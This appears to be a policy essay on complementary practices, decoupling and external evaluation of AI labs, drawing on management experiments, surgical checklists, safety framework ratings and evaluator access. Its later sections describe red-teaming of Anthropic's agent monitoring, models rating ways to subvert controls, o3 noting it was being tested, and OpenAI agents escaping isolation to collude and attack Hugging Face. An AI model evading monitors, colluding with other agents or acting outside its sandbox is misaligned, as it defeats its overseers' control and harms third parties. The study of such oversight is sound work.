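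Ennen and Richter explain this by arguing that complementarity is a property of whole systems, so a researcher who tests two practices at a time will miss it. They may be right, but a study of a whole system can also find a positive result more easily when there is no complementarity. Suppose ten practices each add 1 to a firm's performance and have no effect on each other. A firm with all ten will outperform a firm with none by 10, and a researcher who compares only these two firms can't tell whether the difference comes from separate effects or from complementarity. Ennen and Richter did look for benefits beyond the sum of the parts when classifying the studies, but they acknowledge that studies of systems provide little information about what each practice contributes.

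Tests of pairs have the opposite problem, since an interaction is hard to detect even when it exists. Suppose a survey covers n firms, a quarter of them with both practices, a quarter with neither and a quarter with each one alone. Let σ² be the variance in performance among firms with the same practices. The average effect of one practice is the difference between two halves of the sample, so its variance is

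σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n.

Estimating the interaction takes all four quarters separately, and the variance is

4 × σ²/(n/4) = 16σ²/n.

The survey therefore needs four times as many firms to measure the interaction as precisely as the average effect. Some pairs that appeared unrelated may have had an interaction too small to detect in this sample.

Two other patterns in the review bear on external evaluation. First, combining unlike things tended to work better than combining like ones. In one study, research ability and expertise in patent law were substitutes, while in another, chemical companies gained more from moving early on environmental policy if they were already good at improving their processes. Second, the mixed results among the systems studies came from relations between firms, such as alliances or dealings with suppliers, while practices within one organisation complemented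 each other more reliably. External evaluation is a relation between organisations, so the results from inside firms may not carry over. An evaluator isn't much like a supplier, though, and I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison.

The 73 studies compared firms that had chosen their own practices, and none was an experiment. Nearly all measured performance at a single point in time or over a short period.

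### Why well-run firms can mislead researchers

If good managers adopt every promising practice and also run everything else well, their firms will do well whether or not the practices help each other. Suppose two practices each add 2 to a firm's performance and don't interact. With neither practice, ordinary firms would score 100 and well-run firms 110. All the well-run firms adopt both practices, and ordinary firms adopt one or none.

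A researcher will then observe an average score of 100 for firms with neither practice, 102 for firms with one and 114 for firms with both. Because 114 + 100 exceeds 102 + 102 by 10, the test for complements gives an apparent interaction of 10, all of which comes from better management.

The error can also go the other way, making complements look like substitutes. Suppose that at an ordinary firm, each of two practices adds 2 on its own and both together add 8. But the only firms that adopt just one practice are those where it happens to be worth 6 and the other would be very expensive to introduce. The researcher observes a gain of 0 with neither practice, 6 with either one alone and 8 with both, and concludes that the practices are substitutes.

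Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same firm over time. If a mill has always been well run, its good management affects its figures both before and after a change, so it doesn't distort the comparison. Following the same firm doesn't help if a new manager introduces teams in the same month as a better maintenance schedule. In the steel industry, the older lines that adopted the full set of practices had new owners, who may well have changed other things too.

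Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complementarity in Organizational Design*, analysed these errors and proposed a way around them. A simplified version of the problem looks like this. Let A and B be 1 if a firm has each practice and 0 if it doesn't. The firm's performance is

y = m + (a + u)A + (b + v)B + cAB.

Here m is how well the firm would do with neither practice, and a and b are the average benefits of the two practices. The terms u and v are the extra benefit each practice has at this particular firm. Managers may have a good idea of u and v, but researchers can't see them. The practices are complements if c is positive.

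Since managers act on what they know, firms with both practices tend to have unusual values of u and v. Athey and Stern show that the direction of the resulting error depends on whether the practices are complements and whether u and v tend to be high at the same firms. They also show that several statistical procedures can all be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that they are right.

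Their remedy is to estimate the performance equation together with equations for why firms adopt each practice. This requires something that affects adoption but is unrelated to the hidden benefits. Organizations and Markets describes the method as finding a separate outside influence for each practice. For example, one state might subsidise outside evaluations of AI models, while a different set of states might make it cheap to keep the records that evaluators need. Labs would then have both practices, one or neither for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

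Influences of this kind are hard to find. The Illinois law that requires annual audits applies to large developers, which differ from small ones in many other ways, so comparing labs the law covers with labs it doesn't would bring back the problem the method is meant to solve. Even a perfect influence would be of limited use because there are only a few labs to study.

Researchers can also use this method to test whether firms choose practices sensibly, instead of just assuming it, as they often do with other methods. If managers choose well, the interaction c should affect their decisions to adopt as well as their firms' performance. If c is large in the performance equation but doesn't seem to influence adoption, managers are probably overlooking it.

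### What an ideal experiment would vary

An experiment could avoid most of these difficulties by assigning the practices at random. Suppose a large AI company is about to release 80 small products. For each one it draws lots twice, once to decide whether outsiders will evaluate it, and once to decide whether a named manager must respond to all safety findings before release. This produces four groups of about 20 products each. The company then counts the serious flaws fixed before release and those that customers found later.

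With all four groups, the company can test whether the rule about responding is a prerequisite for evaluation, only a complement, or neither. Eighty products might not be enough to measure the interaction reliably, for the reason given above. The groups could also contaminate each other, since managers who get used to answering reports on one product may start answering them on their other products.

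Ichniowski and Shaw raise a different objection to experiments. Random assignment gives the average benefit over all firms, including those that would never have chosen the practice. If the practice is worth 10 to half the firms and 2 to the others, the average of 6 is wrong for every firm. A manager who wants to know what will happen at her own firm may learn more from similar firms that chose the practice.

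I think this point is fair for managers but weaker for regulators. A government considering a law that would make every lab hire an evaluator needs something close to the average result across willing and unwilling labs. Results from labs that volunteered would probably make the law look better than it would be.

### The Indian weaving experiment

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports the original results of a randomised experiment on management in large firms that began in 2008. The firms were family-owned cotton-weaving companies near Mumbai, with about 270 employees on average.

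Before the experiment, 93% of the plants assigned to the full programme recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type. None had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them. An international consulting firm listed 38 practices that are normal in American, European and Japanese factories, covering areas such as quality control, maintenance and stock-keeping.

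All the plants in the experiment received a month of diagnosis, ending in a detailed report with recommendations. The consultants then spent four months helping the treatment plants carry out the recommendations. The control plants received only the diagnosis.

Treatment plants increased their use of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points, and control plants by 12. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year. In the follow-up study, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) estimated the profit gain at about $325,000 per plant per year.

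Many directors were sceptical, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes to quality and stock control in one part of the factory. When these showed results, the firms extended them and went on to harder changes in operations and staffing. In these plants, the first few practices evidently brought enough benefit on their own to persuade people to continue.

A lottery decided which firms got the help, so better management beforehand probably doesn't explain the gains. But the economists assigned the help as a package and didn't vary the 38 practices separately. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not which practices depended on which. Some dependencies are clear without an experiment. For example, a mill can't manage its yarn stock scientifically until it records what yarn comes in and goes out.

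The sample was also small, with 11 firms in the treatment group and 6 in the control group, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Experimental Notes*. The firms were volunteers. Consultants approached 66, of which 34 showed interest and 17 took part. The firms that joined had similar assets and management quality to those that didn't, according to an earlier version of the study by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011).

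The control plants are the closest parallel to an AI lab that receives an external evaluation and nothing else. An outsider examined them, told them what was wrong and left them to deal with it. They made some changes, while more than 100 other plants in the area made none on average. A report alone can evidently have some effect, though here it had about a third of the effect of a report with help.

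Even at heavily discounted rates, the project spent about $20,000 on help for each control plant and $75,000 for each treatment plant, or roughly $1,700 and $2,000 respectively for each percentage point of adoption. A firm with little to spend could reasonably have started with the diagnosis, at least if it expected the changes to last.

### Which changes lasted

When the economists went back in 2017, treatment plants were using 46% of the practices, compared with 25% before the experiment and 60% at the end of it. Control plants were using 32%, compared with 28% before and 40% at the end. The treatment plants had lost 40% of their improvement and the control plants about two-thirds. Each percentage point of improvement that remained had cost about $3,600 in the treatment plants and $5,000 in the control plants, so the help now looks like better value.

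Bloom and colleagues suggest that large improvements may last better because the practices support each other, so a plant with only a few of them is less stable. They add that with so few plants, the difference could be chance. Four months of working alongside a consultant could also have made the habits last, whether or not the practices support each other.

Within the treatment firms, the practices spread to plants where the consultants had never worked, and by 2017 these plants used about as many of the practices as the plants the consultants had helped. The treatment firms had also adopted more marketing practices than the control firms, although marketing was not part of the programme. This is consistent with improvements in one area making improvements elsewhere more worthwhile. A simpler possibility is that the owners had learned to trust outside advice, and they did hire more consultants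 afterwards.

The follow-up found that every treatment plant improved during the experiment and slipped back afterwards, rather than improving continuously as some admirers of Toyota's methods would have predicted. The arrival of a new plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices dropped in these treatment plants. Across all plants, directors also dropped practices when other business took up their time or when they decided a practice wasn't worth the trouble.

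Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them. These included recording defects by type, disposing of old stock and maintaining machines before they broke down, which were closely tied to the early improvements in quality and stock levels. Plants were most likely to give up practices that needed managers' attention every day, such as daily meetings about defects, and practices that involved posting something on a wall, such as written weaving procedures or charts of each weaver's efficiency.

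## Practices adopted in name only

An organisation can keep a practice on paper but work as it did before. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). It is harder to notice than a practice being dropped, as when the economists saw that the Indian mills had stopped holding daily meetings about defects.

Meyer and Rowan argue that a hospital or school with the departments and programmes people expect finds it easier to attract money and support, even if those things do nothing for its work. But rules written for everyone often suit a particular job badly, so managers keep the formal rules and let staff do the job however they can. Managers also avoid measuring results too closely, because good measurements would expose the gap between the rules and the work. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information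 on cure rates.

Because inspectors threaten this arrangement, Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations would keep inspections to a minimum and turn those they had to accept into ceremonies. Outsiders often cooperate, as when an accrediting agency takes a school's credentials at face value. Staff need not be committing fraud, and may sincerely believe in the policy and work hard to make up for its defects.

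Meyer and Rowan proposed a theory and reported no measurements. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge an organisation's output. Safety work at an AI lab fits that description, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented.

### Broken promises, useless promises and early pilots

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish policy–practice gaps, where an organisation doesn't do what its policy says, from means–ends gaps, where it does but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. They argue that growing demands for accountability have made means–ends gaps the more common and more consequential kind.

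Suppose a lab promises that outsiders will test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and then launches five models in a year. If outsiders test only two, the lab has broken its promise. But the lab could keep its promise and still learn almost nothing about the danger if outsiders test all five with questions whose answers are in any textbook.

A compliance auditor would catch a lab that broke its promise to run a test, but would pass one that ran a useless test as promised. More auditing might make things worse, because the lab would put more effort into documenting a test that doesn't work. Bromley and Powell list similar consequences of means–ends gaps: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from the organisation's main goals.

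An honest pilot can look like either kind of decoupling because it is small and may achieve little at first, and the intentions behind it are hard to establish. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the decoupling could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone intending it.

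A pilot is easier to judge by what the organisation does with it. A genuine pilot has a question to answer and a date by which somebody will decide whether to extend it, and the organisation changes the next round based on what people learned. A lab that announces one small pilot after another on the same terms is closer to what Meyer and Rowan described, an organisation that deflects criticism of the present by promising reform.

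METR's three weeks at Anthropic covered only some of the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents, but METR found real flaws, so the exercise was more than a formality. Later rounds will determine whether it was also the start of something larger. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a lab publish which of its evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and then report its progress. That would help outsiders tell whether a pilot is a first step or only a gesture, including in the case of OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access. A later section compares that pledge with the terms of OpenAI's first pilot.

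### The surgical checklist

Surgery offers an unusually clear comparison between introducing a practice with a lot of support and introducing it almost everywhere at once. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies and the count of sponges and needles.

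In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tried the checklist in one to four operating rooms at each of eight hospitals in eight countries. Each hospital had a local investigator leading the project, a full-time data collector and the support of its administration. The investigators first received information about where their own hospital was falling short. The organisers then helped train the staff and visited each site.

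From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after each hospital adopted its checklist.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
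| Patients or procedures, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario they fell by about 8%, which could be chance, and complications hardly changed.

One explanation is that Ontario's staff ticked the boxes without making the checks. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted those figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The hospitals reported their own compliance, typically through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse. Even in the eight well-supported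 hospitals, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34.2% to 56.7%.

Box-ticking isn't the only possibility, though. The Ontario study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Ignoring differences between hospitals, the standard error of the change in the death rate is

√(0.0071 × 0.9929 / 109,341 + 0.0065 × 0.9935 / 106,370) ≈ 0.00035,

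or 0.035 percentage points. A study has about an 80% chance of detecting a change 2.8 times its standard error, which here is 0.1 points, or 14% of the original death rate. A real fall of 8% could easily have escaped detection, though it would have meant about 64 fewer deaths in the three months. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. It leaves room for a worthwhile benefit, but not for one as large as in the eight hospitals.

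The original result was less certain than it looks because it rests on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 afterwards. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the closest match to Ontario, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be due to chance. The complication rate in those hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, a drop too large to dismiss as chance.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, but that can't explain much of the difference. About 61% had surgery without being admitted to hospital, and a fifth of all procedures were on the eye, so there were fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. But among admitted patients, the death rate started close to that of the eight hospitals, at 1.71%, and fell only to 1.58%.

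Neither study had a comparison group that went without the checklist during the same months. If surgery was getting safer anyway, some of the improvement attributed to the checklist would have happened without it. The eight hospitals had also learned about their own weaknesses just before they began using the checklist, and that knowledge alone could have changed behaviour. No hospital had the local leader and the feedback without the checklist, so there is no data for f(0,1), as defined earlier.

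Urbach and colleagues point out that the only other studies with effects as large as the original's had included team training or a more comprehensive safety system. This suggests that the checklist and training work better together. However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had also used some special intervention or educational programme, so the presence of training alone can't explain why the checklist succeeded in some studies and not in others. The quality of the training might, but the survey didn't measure it.

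Other hospitals had similar results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study of hospitals that also added team development, training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and most other kinds of infection showed no clear change.

### Intensive care in Michigan and England

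Doctors in intensive care often put a thin tube called a catheter into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported on 103 intensive-care units, most of them in Michigan, that adopted five precautions, including washing hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine and removing catheters as soon as possible.

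Besides the checklist, each unit had a doctor and a nurse leading the work, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and staff regularly saw their unit's infection rates. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

England then ran its own version, in which groups of units joined at different times over two years (Bion, Richardson and colleagues, 2013, *‘Matching Michigan’*). In adult units the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48, almost exactly the rate Michigan had reached. Anyone who looked only at the rates before and after would have called the programme a success.

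The staggered start allowed a better test of whether the programme caused the fall. If it did, infections should have dropped faster in each group after its training, but they didn't. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme could hardly have prevented, fell in parallel. Most of the improvement was therefore probably part of a wider trend. The Michigan study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of its fall had the same cause.

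For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues sent observers into 19 English units. They found that the programme had changed little in most of the participating units. English hospitals had already been through government campaigns against infection, so many staff thought they were doing the right things and regarded the programme as one more demand from above. Doctors and nurses in Michigan had been more inclined to treat their programme as their own.

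This account is consistent with decoupling, but also with substitution, in which a unit gains little from a programme because it already takes the five precautions being taught, however sincerely its staff take part. England's lower starting rate suggests that many units already took them. An external evaluation could add little for the same harmless reason at a lab whose own testing is already good.

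### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to the labs' safety frameworks than hospitals are. Hospitals at least share the aim of keeping patients alive, while chemical companies made public promises about harm to other people. The American industry association introduced the programme a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Members had to adopt its codes of practice, but in the early years the programme didn't require outside verification that they followed the codes, and the association didn't punish those that fell behind.

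*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of a chemical industry self-regulation program with those of other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. Firms with worse records were also more likely to belong, as one would expect if membership gave them cover.

The comparison has weaknesses. Members and non-members differed in ways that may have affected how fast they could improve, and the programme might have raised standards across the industry, which would hide its benefit. The programme also covered matters that don't appear in emissions figures, such as communication with neighbours. Still, if membership had sharply reduced members' pollution, ten years of data would probably have shown some sign of it.

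King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Their evidence shows that a programme without sanctions did poorly, but establishing sanctions as a prerequisite would also require evidence that a similar programme with them did better. Such a programme might have worked, or it might have led firms to write easier codes.

### How raters score the labs' promises

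*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, contains the most detailed ratings of safety frameworks. It scores 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers made the initial judgements and two others reviewed them.

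Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score applies to its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

Several criteria concern outsiders.

| What the company promises | Highest score | Company |
|---|---|---|
| External audits or reviews | 90% | G42 |
| Outsiders repeat its capability tests | 50% | Anthropic |
| Outsiders verify its security measures | 25% | Anthropic and OpenAI |
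| Outsiders verify its safeguards against misuse | 25% | OpenAI and G42 |
| It will not interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | None |

G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising an annual audit. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, so that score warrants some caution. Anthropic received 75% on the same criterion for promising a review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. Such a review can detect departures from the procedures but can't establish whether the procedures achieve their purpose.

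The bottom row shows that no company promised to let evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An evaluator who faced interference therefore couldn't point to a written commitment against it, but this doesn't show that any company has suppressed a report.

### What "as appropriate" leaves open

The raters gave less credit for phrases like "we may consider" than for "we will". By that standard, the leading labs' promises of external evaluation "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible" are weak.

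A promise of external testing "as appropriate" leaves the lab to decide whether a given model needs outside testing, who will do it, how long they get and what they may examine. A lab that invited nobody for a year could say that no occasion had been appropriate, so almost nothing it did would count as breaking the promise. "When feasible" has an additional problem, because the lab helps determine what is feasible. If it sets a launch date ten days away, a month of testing becomes infeasible.

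Outsiders could check a promise such as "An evaluator of our choosing will test every new model for at least three weeks before we use it internally, and we will publish the dates." The lab could still pick a weak evaluator.

Labs have legitimate reasons to avoid rigid promises about evaluation. Qualified evaluators are scarce and methods change quickly, so such a promise might commit a lab to tests that are no longer informative. California also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer.

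Companies can quietly weaken the wording of their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had written that red-teaming and revised threat models "will" lead to updates of its safety cases (the structured arguments that a model is safe enough), but later wrote that such updates "may" follow if monitoring showed they were necessary. Neither company clearly explained its changes. A later section covers changes to companies' promises to pause development.

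### From promises to practice

A framework score measures what a company has written, but the company's conduct can be worse or better. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR attack its monitoring systems, although its policy at the time promised external evaluation only "as appropriate".

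Other ratings also depend heavily on the choice of evidence. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The rating project AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as published safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had made more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's wording left it more discretion.

Companies may also make promises more easily when they are under less pressure to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that SaferAI considers at the frontier scored highest. Those companies may have better policies, but a company whose models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold can also promise strict measures at that threshold without expecting to carry them out.

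The raters acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company can score well for promising an audit and then choose an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to do it properly. The scores also can't be used to determine whether one practice depends on another. The overall score is a weighted average, so promising external evaluation usually adds the same amount whether or not the company has also promised that somebody will respond to the findings. For some criteria, the raters count only the better of two approaches. This treats internal and external testing as perfect substitutes, so a company with weak internal testing can receive full marks if outsiders do the testing well.

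SaferAI calculates that a company adopting the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The figure indicates what companies are already willing to promise. But if the value of outside testing depends on who responds to it, a company could raise its score substantially without becoming any safer by copying only the testing commitments.

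## What evaluators may see and whom they may ask

The value of external testing depends on what the testers can examine. An evaluator who gets a model to write working attack code has shown that it can do so, even if she had only API access and a single afternoon. If she fails, she has shown much less, because the model may have refused, she may have prompted it badly, or she may have run out of time. Limited access can therefore reveal that a model is dangerous, but it provides only weak evidence that a model is safe, which is usually what a lab wants to establish before a launch.

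### How far into the model evaluators can look

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from time to work on it. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word fragment, and lets them train the model further on their own data (fine-tuning). With white-box access, they can also inspect and alter the model's internal states.

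The paper combines these into three Access Levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | What evaluators can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusal training or filters | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | Obvious dangers and weaknesses |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the lab ran its own tests | More reliable estimates of ability, and targeted tests of safeguards |
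| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | The most accurate estimates of ability, and whether the lab's reported results hold up |

Every level allows evaluators at least 20 business days, which the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so that exercise did not meet even the lowest level's time requirement. The authors think labs could offer AL2 now. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model.

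Grey-box access helps partly because it reduces the number of answers an evaluator has to sample. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 300 answers has only a 26% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26. She would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance. If she can see the model's probabilities, she can calculate the chance of that answer directly by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. This works only if she already knows the wording to check.

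If a model refuses to help with a weapon, an evaluator can't tell whether it has the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning can help resolve this because further training may remove the refusal. On openly available models, white-box methods have also uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed.

When evaluators are measuring a known behaviour, deeper access to the model can partly make up for a shortage of time, because an evaluator who sees the probabilities needs fewer samples. Extra information doesn't help in the same way, because evaluators need time to read it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a short evaluation reduces the value of detailed documents about the model.

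### How much an auditor can say about the company

Even with unlimited access to one model, evaluators learn little about the lab's other models or how its staff decide what to release. Brundage and colleagues use the four levels of assurance mentioned earlier, which they call AI Assurance Levels, for conclusions about the company. The costs below are their own estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

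| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can detect | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
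| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still mislead people about the company. A lab may guard its public product well while its own engineers use a version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions, or it may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call the resulting mistakes abstraction errors, because the auditor treats a part as the whole. At AAL-2 and above, auditors reduce one source of error by confirming that they tested the model the lab has deployed.

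A high level on one scale doesn't imply a high level on the other. An evaluator with white-box access to a single model for six weeks could meet the conditions for AL3 and still have almost no basis for judging the company. An auditor at AAL-2 needs only grey-box access, but also months of work, records of past decisions, and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. A lab that advertises "deep access" should therefore specify what evaluators had access to.

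### What the lab has to supply

Evaluators need more than the version of the model that customers will use. To estimate the worst a model could do, they need a version without refusal training and with the filters switched off. They may also need checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3, whose written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in over 20% later. Such behaviour can also stop being visible before training ends, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model may never learn about it.

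Evaluators can use a lab's documents to decide where to look. Incident logs show which safeguards have failed before, and the lab's own test reports may show that it tried only weak attacks. Preparing these files takes work, since lawyers may have to remove personal data and unrelated secrets. Labs also worry that a document they share may be disclosed in a lawsuit. This worry is reasonable because a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a breach of its systems.

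Evaluators need access to the live infrastructure to answer questions about monitoring or containment. If they attacked a lab-built copy from their own offices instead, they would find it hard to verify that it matched the original, which changes constantly. A simulated attack on live systems may set off alarms or interrupt real work. Labs can limit this by labelling the evaluators' traffic so that the staff who handle alerts can filter it out.

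Staff have to explain how the systems fit together, demonstrate them and answer questions during the work. Security teams have to vet the evaluators and issue them laptops. A liaison, one employee who arranges meetings and tracks down missing files, can save the evaluators days of waiting. The evaluators also need computing power and permission to send the model large numbers of requests.

Nobody can list in advance every file evaluators will need, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that labs give them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment research, and give a reason whenever they refuse a further request. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors treat unjustified refusals as evidence against the lab, as financial auditors do.

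### The security objection

The more outsiders can see, the more they can leak. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven types of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what evaluators observe
- manipulation of the model
- circumvention of its safety measures
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
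- stolen login credentials
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

Their study, from the British defence institute RUSI with support from Google, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes a standoff in which labs restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators then lack the information to do their work properly.

Labs have good reason to be careful. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. A stolen model would be worse, since it would run without the lab's safeguards.

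Charnock and colleagues reply that deep access can be safer on the lab's premises than over the internet. A hacker could steal a remote evaluator's credentials from her own organisation. If she works in the lab's office on its equipment, the lab can record what she opens, stop her from copying files and cut off her access immediately. Other industries work this way. A bank must give visiting inspectors from the European Central Bank a lockable room with workstations, and the inspectors can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts often read an opponent's source code on a secured computer and leave without a copy.

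This reply is strong for anything a person could steal as a file, including the model's weights, but weaker for what people learn and remember. An evaluator who spends months in an office will overhear conversations and learn how the company solves problems, and laptop policies can't prevent that. Labs can separate her from unrelated work and bar her from joining a competitor for a year or so. Charnock and colleagues add that she might then be less of a risk than the lab's own employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

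Stronger security can also make the evaluation worse. A chaperone who keeps visitors away from trade secrets also hears what employees tell them about safety. Labs could escort visitors through the building but leave them alone with the people they interview.

Engineers are also working on ways for labs and evaluators to share less with each other. In one approach, the model and the evaluator's tests both run inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Anthropic and AISI have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems outside normal operations.

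### Three weeks at Anthropic

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, described earlier, was a small test of what deep access can achieve. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) identifies David Rein as the employee who did the work. Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions and comment on his work. He wrote a 26-page report for the company, and a redacted version went to some of his METR colleagues.

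Rein found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, one within a day. None of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. He expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any particular attack. He also suspected that five to twenty other basic flaws remained.

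He also measured how well Anthropic's models could judge ways to subvert its controls. He gave them 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones to sort. The best model got 59% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. On 32 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is √(0.25/32), or about 9 percentage points, so the model may have been guessing. A human specialist got about 90% right on a sample of 12.

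The result makes the listed flaws less worrying, because a weakness matters less while the models are unlikely to find it. Rein said that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on how little the models knew about it. An evaluator had to study both the monitoring and the models to learn this. The reassurance could disappear with a more capable model, even if Anthropic left its monitoring unchanged.

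The pilot was too small to cover everything. The published account describes no test of what happens after an alarm, such as whether the right person reads it in time. His findings also applied to early March, but details weren't public until May.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. As part of the assessment, all four companies answered a long questionnaire that METR designed, and according to Charnock and colleagues their answers included information that wasn't public. Evaluators can therefore learn something about a lab's internal practices without working there, although they have to take more of it on trust.

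### Six days at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve data as proof. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems that began on 11 July. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning did not cover these exercises.

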